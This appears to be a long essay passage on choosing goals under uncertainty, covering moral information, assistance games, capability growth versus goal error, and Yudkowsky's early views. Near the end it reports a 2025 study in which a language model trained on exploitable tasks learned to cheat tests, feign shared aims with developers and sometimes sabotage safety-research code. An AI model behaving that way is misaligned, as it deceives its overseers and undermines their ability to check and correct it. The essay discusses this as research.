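For someone who wants above all to do what is right, settling on goals partly means answering moral questions. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat a better answer to such a question as information whose value one can estimate in the same way. They argue that this information can be very valuable, particularly to someone deciding how to use a career or a large sum of money.

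Suppose a foundation has £10 million to spend on either human health or animal welfare. Each million spent on health does 10 units of good. Each million spent on animals does 30 units if animal suffering matters a great deal and 2 units if it matters only a little. The trustees think there is a 20% chance that it matters a great deal, so they expect 76 units from animal welfare and 100 from health. If they could learn the answer before choosing, they would have a 20% chance of choosing animal welfare and getting 300 units, and an 80% chance of choosing health and getting 100, for an average of 140. They could therefore spend up to about £2.9 million of the budget on finding out and still expect to do at least as much good as by giving everything to health now.

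They can't buy a definite answer. Suppose a careful study of the arguments has a one-in-three chance of raising their probability from 20% to 40%, and otherwise lowers it to 10%. They would switch to animal welfare at 40%, where it is worth 132 units, and stay with health at 10%. The study raises their expected result from 100 units to about 111, so they should be willing to spend up to about £1 million on it. If the arguments could raise their probability to 25% at most, they would choose health whatever they read, and the study would be worth nothing to them.

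These sums have to put good done for animals and good done for people on a single scale. The student had the same difficulty comparing success in engineering with success in translating, but here the moral views may also imply different scales. One advantage of moral inquiry over hers is that a good argument about animal suffering can guide everyone who reads it, while only she can use the discovery that she would love nursing.

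### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An AI assistant can often learn its goal by asking, since the person it works for may already know what she wants. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is too busy to answer at first. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and waits until she returns to ask about the filling.

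The robot can do this because it learns the goal and acts on it in a single plan. If it had to finish learning the goal before acting, it would do nothing until she returned, and if it stopped learning once it started to act, it would have to guess the filling. *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, a post on LessWrong, adds that such an assistant has an incentive to ask each question only when the answer becomes relevant. For example, the robot doesn't need to ask how she wants her walls painted before it bakes.

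*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a version in which the assistant learns nothing about the goal until a certain time and then learns it completely. Until then, the assistant does best by trading off its expected reward against its ability to pursue each possible goal later. A student who is sure to find out her goal between the two periods is in a similar position.

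In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider an assistant with conflicting evidence about a goal. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always picks cake. The assistant has to balance getting reward now, learning what she really wants, and staying able to provide it. To stay able, it scores the damage an action does by calculating, for each goal Alice might have, how much worse the best achievable result would become if it took the action instead of doing nothing. It counts improvements as zero and averages over the goals.

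Suppose she is equally likely to want cake or toast, and the right one is worth 10. In the simulated kitchen, both need dough. Making dough damages neither goal, so the program makes it. Turning the dough into a cake would lose 10 if she wanted toast. The average damage is therefore about 5, which cancels the expected gain of 5. Doing nothing for the moment keeps nearly all of that expected gain and does no damage, so the program stops. It penalises damaging actions but not whole plans, so it can start a recipe that will later require a choice.

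Making dough is a general preparation only for some lists of goals. In the kitchen, flour can also be made directly into pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their program two sets of values. One rated cake at 3, pasta at 1 and toast at 0, while the other rated toast at 3, pasta at 1 and cake at 0. If one of the two sets is entirely right, Alice wants cake or toast, and the program should make dough. But if each set could be wrong about a different item, she might want neither, and the program should save the flour for pasta. The right action therefore depends on how much the program doubts the two sets. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their methods only in this small simulation, and even the better ones sometimes did nothing when making dough was the right choice.

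They also give an example where asking is clearly worthwhile. An assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. Either saving an hour matters nine times as much to her as saving a dollar, or the reverse. The table shows the total cost of each flight in both cases.

| Flight | Cost if time matters more | Cost if money matters more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
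| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

If the two views are equally likely and their numbers can be compared directly, the assistant should book the five-hour flight, the robust choice, when it cannot ask Alice what she prefers. If it can ask, it will book the best flight for her actual preference, at a cost of 18 either way. Her answer is worth 17 and takes her only a few seconds to give, so asking is much better than settling for the robust choice.

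Asking works less well if the person doesn't know what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies someone who learns how much she likes each of several options by trying them, while a robot sees what she picks but not how much she enjoys it. People who do better alone do not always do better with the robot's help. The robot can help a person more if her choices make it clear which options she has enjoyed. A careers adviser similarly depends on what a student does next to learn how each trial went.

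Other researchers avoid inferring the goal at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that an assistant should increase the person's ability to control her surroundings, because inferring a goal is difficult when there are many candidates. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant similarly tries to let the person reach a wide range of outcomes through her own actions. This is the closest counterpart in AI to giving a student a general skill, and it has the same weakness. An assistant that helps Alice reach every possible outcome may spend most of its effort on outcomes she will never want.

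Inferring goals may also be getting easier. Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Changing preferences are another obstacle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference vary between rounds, and proves that some versions of the game have fundamental limits on learning the best way to help.

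Assistance games mostly concern what a system should do once it has someone to help. They give less guidance on what a company should teach a language model before it has a user to ask. The company can build broad ability first and have the model ask about the goal later, because a question takes little of the user's time. The student can't find out her goal by asking, because no one she could ask already knows it.

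### Goals that grow out of practice

All these calculations assume that there is a goal to find. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often come to value something by working at it. Someone who takes a music appreciation class may not yet care much for the music, but she has some sense that it is worth caring about and hopes to learn why by listening and studying. Callard thinks taking the class can be rational even though the student cannot yet fully grasp the value she is trying to acquire. Her reasons are provisional, and she expects to understand them better as she learns.

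If Callard is right, a period of pure inquiry could fail even if the student examined herself honestly, because what she would come to love about nursing isn't yet part of what she wants. Someone acquiring a value is also learning about it, not merely making herself want something. The student in the music class, for example, can misunderstand the music, and she can tell that she is getting better at hearing what is good in it.

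This favours committing to something specific. Suppose that studying nursing for two periods would make nursing the student's goal with probability *c*, and that the training would otherwise be worth nothing to her. Suppose also that studying it for less time would leave the four goals equally likely. Two periods of nursing are then worth 100*c*, and mathematics is worth 35 if she learns nothing more about her goal, so she should choose nursing if *c* is above 35%. She could do so without already knowing that she wanted to be a nurse, as long as she had a reasonable chance of coming to want that.

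She would still need some reason to choose nursing over the other careers. Callard's aspiring music lover starts with a faint sense of music's value, and a student with no such sense of any career cannot aspire to one in this way. Visiting workplaces may help her find a career that attracts her enough to begin. But the visits can also mislead her. If nurses come to love their work only after a year or two, a student who spends a day on a ward and feels nothing has learned very little about whether she would come to love it.

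## When ability grows faster than goals are settled

The argument's sixth premise is that becoming more able before the goals are settled does no harm. In the examples so far, the worst result of learning the wrong thing has mostly been wasted time. But an agent that acts on a wrong goal can do damage, and a more able agent can do more.

### A model of ability and error

An invented model can show when extra ability helps. An agent has ability *k*. If it acts on the right goal, it does *k* units of good. If it acts on a wrong goal, it does *hk* units of harm, so *h* measures how bad a mistake is compared with a success. The probability that the goal is wrong is *e*. The expected value of acting is then:

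(1 − *e*) × *k* − *e* × *hk* = *k* × (1 − *e*(1 + *h*))

More ability helps only if *e* is below 1/(1 + *h*). If a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good (*h* = 4), *e* must be below 20%.

| Chance that the goal is wrong | Ability 10 | Ability 20 | Ability 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −5 | −10 | −20 |

Goal-neutral capability growth means becoming more able without matching progress in settling the goals. In the table, this growth moves the agent right along a row, while settling the goals moves it up a column. Near the break-even point, even a small move up is valuable. With ability 10 and a 19% chance of error, the agent can expect 0.5. Doubling its ability would raise this to 1, and so would lowering the chance of error by one percentage point.

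In this model, extra ability helps the student however likely she is to be wrong. In the two-period example, mathematics followed by the wrong skill is still worth 20, compared with 80 for mathematics followed by the right one, so her *h* is −0.25. Premise 6 is in doubt only when mistakes do harm. The break-even probability of being wrong is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and 1% if it does 99 times as much harm.

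Harm may also grow faster than ability, since people can often repair small mistakes but not large ones. Suppose that an agent with ability *k* does *k*²/10 units of harm when it acts on a wrong goal. An agent with a 20% chance of error then does best with an ability of 20, and above 40 it does worse than with no ability. If it lowers the chance of error to 10%, its best level of ability rises to 45. In this version, the agent should become more able only as fast as it settles its goals.

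Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give reasons to think that *e* and *h* could both be large for a very powerful AI system. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of surroundings, whatever the goals are, so a more intelligent system need not have better goals. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a moral theory, and enforce it exactly, throughout the universe, forever.

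A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. One told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire them to want only to lie quietly on the ground. People want pleasure, relief from suffering and satisfied desires, but a theory based on any one of them leaves out something else that matters. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that philosophers will find a theory without such a gap within fifty years, because philosophers have not found one in more than two thousand years.

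The genie is dangerous because it is powerful, takes its instructions literally, and never lets anyone change them. If people could correct the theory after a week, *h* would be much smaller. Today's language models also usually interpret a request roughly as the person meant it, so literalness seems less of a problem than it did in 2012. But a system can understand what people want without being trained to pursue it.

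### When an agent cannot leave a skill unused

The main defence of premise 6 is that an agent doesn't have to use its skills. It can become more able, notice that its goal is still too uncertain, and do nothing. Kreps similarly assumed that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one. In the model, the agent would act if *e* was below 20% and otherwise do nothing and get 0, so extra ability would never make it worse off.

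However, the agent must know roughly how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose its ability is 10 and it thinks its chance of error is 10% when it is really 30%. It will act, expecting to gain 5, but will lose 5 on average. An agent with an ability of 40 would lose 20 from the same misjudgement.

Even an agent that judges its uncertainty correctly may be tempted to act. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study people who choose a menu now and know that something on it may tempt them later. A person has a preference for commitment if she would rather have a shorter menu. She has self-control if she resists the temptation and picks what she thought better beforehand. Under their conditions, she ranks menus as if each item had a worth, which she judges in advance, and a pull, which she feels when she chooses:

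value of a menu = (highest sum of worth and pull for any item) − (highest pull of any item)

Suppose the student is still working out what she wants. She has learned to program, and an online casino offers her a job. Beforehand, she thought continuing her search was worth 10 and the job 4. The search has a pull of 1 and the job a pull of 5. Worth and pull add up to 11 for the search and 9 for the job, so she continues her search even with the offer. But her menu is worth 11 − 1, or 10, without the offer and only 11 − 5, or 6, with it. The difference of 4 is the effort it takes her to refuse the job. If the job had a pull of 8, its total would be 12, so she would take it, and her menu would be worth 12 − 8, or 4.

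She would have been better off without the offer in both cases, even the one where she turns it down, so a skill can do harm without being used.

Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions also require that combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation Driven Preferences*, argue that this requirement rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. For example, suppose the student thinks that either money or fame will tempt her, but not both, and that each is equally likely. The casino job would tempt her only with money, and a part in a television show only with fame. Resisting either would lower her payoff by 4. With just one of these offers, she expects to lose 2, which leaves her with 8. With both, she is sure to be tempted and lose 4, which leaves her with 6, less than with either offer alone.

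This matters for general skills because they attract more kinds of offers. But the theory does not show how often useful skills lead people to make bad choices. For most students, the benefits of being able to program probably far outweigh the effort of turning down a few jobs.

An agent also cannot rely on leaving a skill unused if other people can use it. A student controls what she does with her own mathematics, but a company that publishes a language model for anyone to copy cannot take it back. Suppose 95% of the model's use does good and 5% does harm. The model is harmful overall if, for the same amount of use, the harm is more than 19 times as great as the good. This is true even if the company's own goals are settled.

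Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 warning from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, about delegating to powerful machines. The more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. Minsky also thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Often the goals themselves are ambiguous, so a better way of giving instructions would not be enough.

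Competition can also push an agent to act too early. Suppose two companies each have a system with an ability of 10, and mistakes are four times as harmful as successes are good. One company thinks it has a 30% chance of giving its system a wrong goal if it acts now, but only a 10% chance if it waits a year. Acting now is worth −5 and waiting is worth 5. But the company thinks its rival is more careless and would have a 40% chance of error, so the rival acting would be worth −10 to everyone, including the company.

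If the rival acts first with probability *r*, waiting is worth 5 − 15*r*. This is worse than the −5 from acting now when *r* is above two thirds, so a company that is confident its rival will act should act now. If the rival is equally confident about the company, both may hurry even though everyone would be better off if both waited. Each company also has an incentive to believe it is the careful one.

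### From having no goal to building a superintelligence

Yudkowsky, who criticised Roko for valuing useful means for their own sake, had earlier made a mistake of his own about what to do without a known goal. As a young man, he argued that not knowing what life is for is a reason to build a superintelligence, a machine much more intelligent than any person. Yudkowsky (1998) set out the argument on a mailing list in three steps:

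1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either nothing has any value, or at least one goal does. If nothing has value, all choices are equally good, so this possibility cannot favour one choice over another. One can therefore act as if some goal has value, without knowing which.
3. A superintelligence is the best way to find out which goals have value, and it would then try to act on them. Building one is therefore worth doing.

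This resembles the advice to learn mathematics, but it relies much more on ability. The student hopes her goal will become clear and mathematics will then help her achieve it. Yudkowsky expected the superintelligence both to find the goal and to pursue it.

The second step is valid if its description of the possibilities is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something has value, in which case building a superintelligence is worth 100. If nothing has value, building it and not building it are both worth 0. Building it therefore has an expected value of 10. If the chance that something has value were 1%, the expected value would be 1, which is still above 0.

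Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have a single answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A reader of the mailing list objected that the answer might differ from person to person, and that someone could still be wrong by the standard that applied to them. In March of the following year, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky said his design for an AI's temporary goals no longer depended on this assumption. The AI only had to assume that one of its options was the most correct, perhaps just for itself. But he still believed in objective goals. In *Re: stability of goals*, he wrote that any rational system would arrive at them, just as it would arrive at the correct speed of light.

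Yudkowsky (1999) put these ideas into a longer guide, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. He wrote that humanity's role was to become or create its successors. He expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than people within a couple of decades, and he expected those minds to be better at designing the next ones. He also wrote that an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to one.

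Later readers have doubted this answer. A machine with no goals would have no reason to do the reasoning. If its programmers made it reason anyway, they would have given it something like a goal, and they would have had to decide what counts as the right answer. A program that concludes that art is valuable will not start painting unless something in its design connects its conclusions to its actions.

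Another member of the mailing list, den Otter, thought that people who did not know the meaning of life should stay alive and enjoy themselves. Once they had abolished suffering and death, they would have forever to look for a deeper meaning, so there was no rush. This is also an argument for keeping options open, since someone who dies cannot act on later discoveries. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Artilects & stuff* that he agreed there would be no rush at that point, but did not see why this was a reason to oppose building an AI.

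Den Otter also compared the two plans by giving them points. He suggested that dying to bring about a superintelligence might earn Yudkowsky 10 points, while living forever would earn him an infinite number. Yudkowsky replied that he would give the first 20 points and the second 5. They were discussing what to do without knowing life's purpose, but they disagreed partly because they already wanted different things.

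### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

*That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes how Yudkowsky's doubts began. In about 2000, it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His first answer was that if nothing was right, respecting their preferences would not be right either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project, and he had hoped nobody would have a good reason to fight over it. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his work and would probably rather not die, whatever the meaning of life turned out to be.

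This doubt undermines the second step of Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that an objective goal exists, and that building a superintelligence is worth 100 if it does. In the other 90% of cases there is no such goal, but people still want to live. The danger to them makes building it worth −20. The expected value is now 10 − 18, or −8. Yudkowsky could leave out the case where life has no meaning only because he assumed that nothing would matter in it.

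Yudkowsky began to consider what goals to give an AI if it would not find the right ones itself. At first he saw this as fixing a small flaw. But he had to work out how to put a morality into a machine, and morality gradually seemed less mysterious. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote at length about designing an AI's goals and warned that success could have arbitrarily good consequences and failure arbitrarily bad ones, depending on how powerful the AI was. This is close to the model above, where both the good and the harm grow with *k*.

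He still hoped that a capable machine would help settle its own goals. In the same work, he described a truly perfect AI as one that would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. In a January 2002 message about the purpose of life, he said he really had to update his guide and wrote that one cannot even say whether life has a meaning without understanding how evolution produced creatures that look for one.

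In a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky rejected the original argument completely. He had assumed that if some reasoning would compel any mind to act, it must be what people mean by "right". He had also treated value as a kind of substance that a meaningless world would lack. Because he thought he had shown he could ignore the case where life was meaningless, he had seen no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely.

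His main lesson was that people cannot plan around a question that confuses them. The question may hide a danger, and a good excuse for not investigating it does not remove that danger. He thought it was reasonable to use vague ideas while looking for better ones, but wrong to build a superintelligence on a best guess.

This would be bad advice for the student. If she refused to act on her best guess about a career, she might never start one, and a wrong guess would probably set her back only a few years. The same caution makes more sense for an irreversible decision that affects everyone. In the model, a best guess with a 5% chance of error is good enough when *h* is 4, but not when *h* is 99.

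Yudkowsky's experience also gives some support to both sides of the argument about ability. For years he expected greater intelligence to find the goal, and he made progress when he worked on the goal itself. But he says three years of thinking about self-improving AI had already taught him habits that kept him from some beginners' mistakes. This is one person's recollection, and he warns that his memory of his earlier reasoning is unreliable.

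### Whether greater ability helps to settle the goals

Ability growth is no longer goal-neutral if it makes an agent less likely to have the wrong goal. Suppose an agent starts with an ability of 10 and a 40% chance of having the wrong goal, and each doubling of ability halves that chance. With *h* at 4, acting is worth −10 at first, 0 after one doubling and 20 after two. The agent should therefore become more able, provided it can use its ability to think about its goals before using it for anything else.

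Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, argued against relying on this in the LessWrong post *General purpose intelligence*. He defended a version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that highly intelligent agents could have almost any final goal. His version excluded goals too complicated for an agent to hold and goals that referred to the agent's own intelligence.

A commenter suggested that the thesis could be false if an agent needs philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and if this ability also leads every agent to the same goal. Armstrong replied that one could say the same of mathematical ability, and asked why philosophy should be different. He accepted that the possibility was hard to rule out, but saw no reason to think it likely.

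The commenter answered that people who can use philosophy to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals, since both involve asking what one ought to do. Philosophers also dislike arbitrary choices, so a good enough philosopher might decide that every goal was arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Mathematics has no obvious connection with goals, so on this view, studying it would make an agent more able without making its goal any clearer.

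Another participant asked why an agent with a clear goal would give it up for being arbitrary, since doing so would not help achieve it. The commenter replied that people may not have such goals, only habits and vaguely worded values, and that philosophy may be their only way to get real goals. If so, philosophical ability could help someone like the student, whose goal has not yet formed, without changing the goal of a machine that already has a definite one.

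Armstrong also argued that mathematicians can show that some sets of axioms are contradictory, but this does not mean that one set is the best. Similarly, philosophers may be able to rule out some goals without finding a single right one. He thought philosophers had made progress on how to make decisions once a goal is given, but none on how to choose better goals. He nevertheless accepted that the commenter had offered a real argument, which provided a little evidence.

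Neither of them had evidence about agents much more intelligent than people, but their exchange suggests that the type of ability matters more than the amount. An agent that wants to settle its goals has better reason to study moral arguments, or its own reactions to different kinds of work, than to study whatever makes it more powerful in general.

Nate Soares, another researcher on the risks of AI, argued in 2022 that ability will tend to spread to new situations more readily than good goals do. He compared training an AI with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants. People became able enough to reach the moon, but they use contraception, so they did not acquire the goal of having as many descendants as possible. Soares thinks the difference arises because false beliefs lead to failures that correct them, whatever a person's goals are. An engineer's bridges will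 fall down if her theory of bridges is false, but not because she builds them for a bad purpose.

In the model, this could mean that ability rises from 10 to 100 while the chance of error rises from 10% to 30%, which would lower the expected value from 5 to −50. But natural selection is only one example, and an important difference is that AI developers can look ahead, test how a system behaves and change its training if they dislike the result. Soares's argument is more worrying if the system behaves very differently in new situations than it did in tests.

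### Training that changes the goals

Premise 6 also assumes that learning a skill does not change the agent's goals. People's goals often change as they learn, as with Schmidtz's scholar who came to love writing. This is usually harmless, and it may even be how someone finds a vocation, but it is more troubling in a machine that others will rely on. Thorstad's key-collecting agent learned an unwanted goal along with a useful skill, and training on long mathematics solutions made Ren and colleagues' models more likely to answer harmful requests.

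Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a more serious case in 2025. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program stop early so that a test appeared to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded, including pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with people who had harmful plans. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code.

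MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also found that telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider bad behaviour, although the model still cheated. One explanation is that the model no longer had to treat itself as breaking the rules. The same training tasks can therefore affect a model's later behaviour differently, depending on how its developers present them.

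In the model, training of this kind changes both *k* and *e*. Suppose a course of training raises ability from 10 to 20 but also raises the chance of a wrong goal from 10% to 20%. With *h* at 4, the expected value falls from 5 to 0. A developer who measured only how well the system wrote programs would think it had improved. Training can also lower *e*, for example when it teaches a system to ask what its user wants. Because behaviour can change as skills improve, developers have to test both after each stage of training.

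### How fast to become more able

An agent that rejects premise 6 could slow down until its goals are clearer. *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996) records an early argument about this between Yudkowsky and a correspondent, Tim Freeman. They were discussing the Singularity, meaning the creation of minds far beyond the human level and the changes that would follow. Yudkowsky wanted to reach it as soon as possible, while Freeman thought the aim should be to maximize the chance that people would reach it at all.

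Freeman argued that nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, or even one stable enhanced person. He accepted that people would suffer during a delay, but thought this was small compared with what everyone would lose if the attempt failed. He recommended research into extending life, so that people could live through the delay. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because civilisation might not last. He thought that if the Singularity had not happened by 2035, it never would. He was more certain that the resulting minds would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day.

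Much of their disagreement was about that last belief. Someone certain that a superintelligence will have the right goals puts *e* at zero, so waiting can only waste time. A substantial *e* is a reason to wait, unless waiting is even more dangerous.

How long an agent should wait before acting depends on what happens during the delay. Suppose an agent has an ability of 10, *h* is 4, and there is a 15% chance that its goal is wrong. Acting now is worth 2.5. If waiting would lower the chance of error to 10%, acting later would be worth 5, so the agent should wait if it has at least a 50% chance of still being able to act. If nobody works on the goal in the meantime and the chance of error stays at 15%, the delay gains nothing. But if the chance of error is 30%, acting is worth −5, and the agent should hold back even if it expects no progress.

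Slowing down can also fail if only the most careful developers pause, because a less careful one may act first, as in the example of the two companies. A pause is easier to defend when the others agree to it and can check that everyone is complying. Delay also means losing benefits, such as the lives a new medicine would have saved. These losses matter more when a technology is probably safe, and less when a mistake would be very harmful and hard to reverse.

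People can speed up the work on goals instead of slowing everything down. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, safety research should stay ahead of research on ability. Yudkowsky's 2001 work had already pointed in this direction. The headings of its policy chapter label regulation and giving up the technology as negative, and selective support as positive.

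But the same research can do both. A method that makes a language model better at following instructions makes it more likely to do what its user wants, but also more useful to a user with bad aims. In the model, suppose a method doubles ability from 10 to 20 and cuts the chance of error from 18% to 15%. With *h* at 4, the expected value rises from 1 to 5. If the chance of error stays at 18%, the value rises only to 2, and if it goes up to 21%, the value falls to −1. Judging such a method requires estimating its effect on the goals, which is usually harder to measure than its effect on ability.

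The student can follow a version of the same policy without giving up much. She can study mathematics while visiting workplaces and talking to people about their jobs, and put off only the choices that would be hard to undo. A company can keep improving a system while limiting what it is allowed to do, much as the robot in the pie example made the dough and waited to ask about the filling. This works as long as the company can enforce those limits. If it is unsure that it can, it has a reason to stop improving the system as well.
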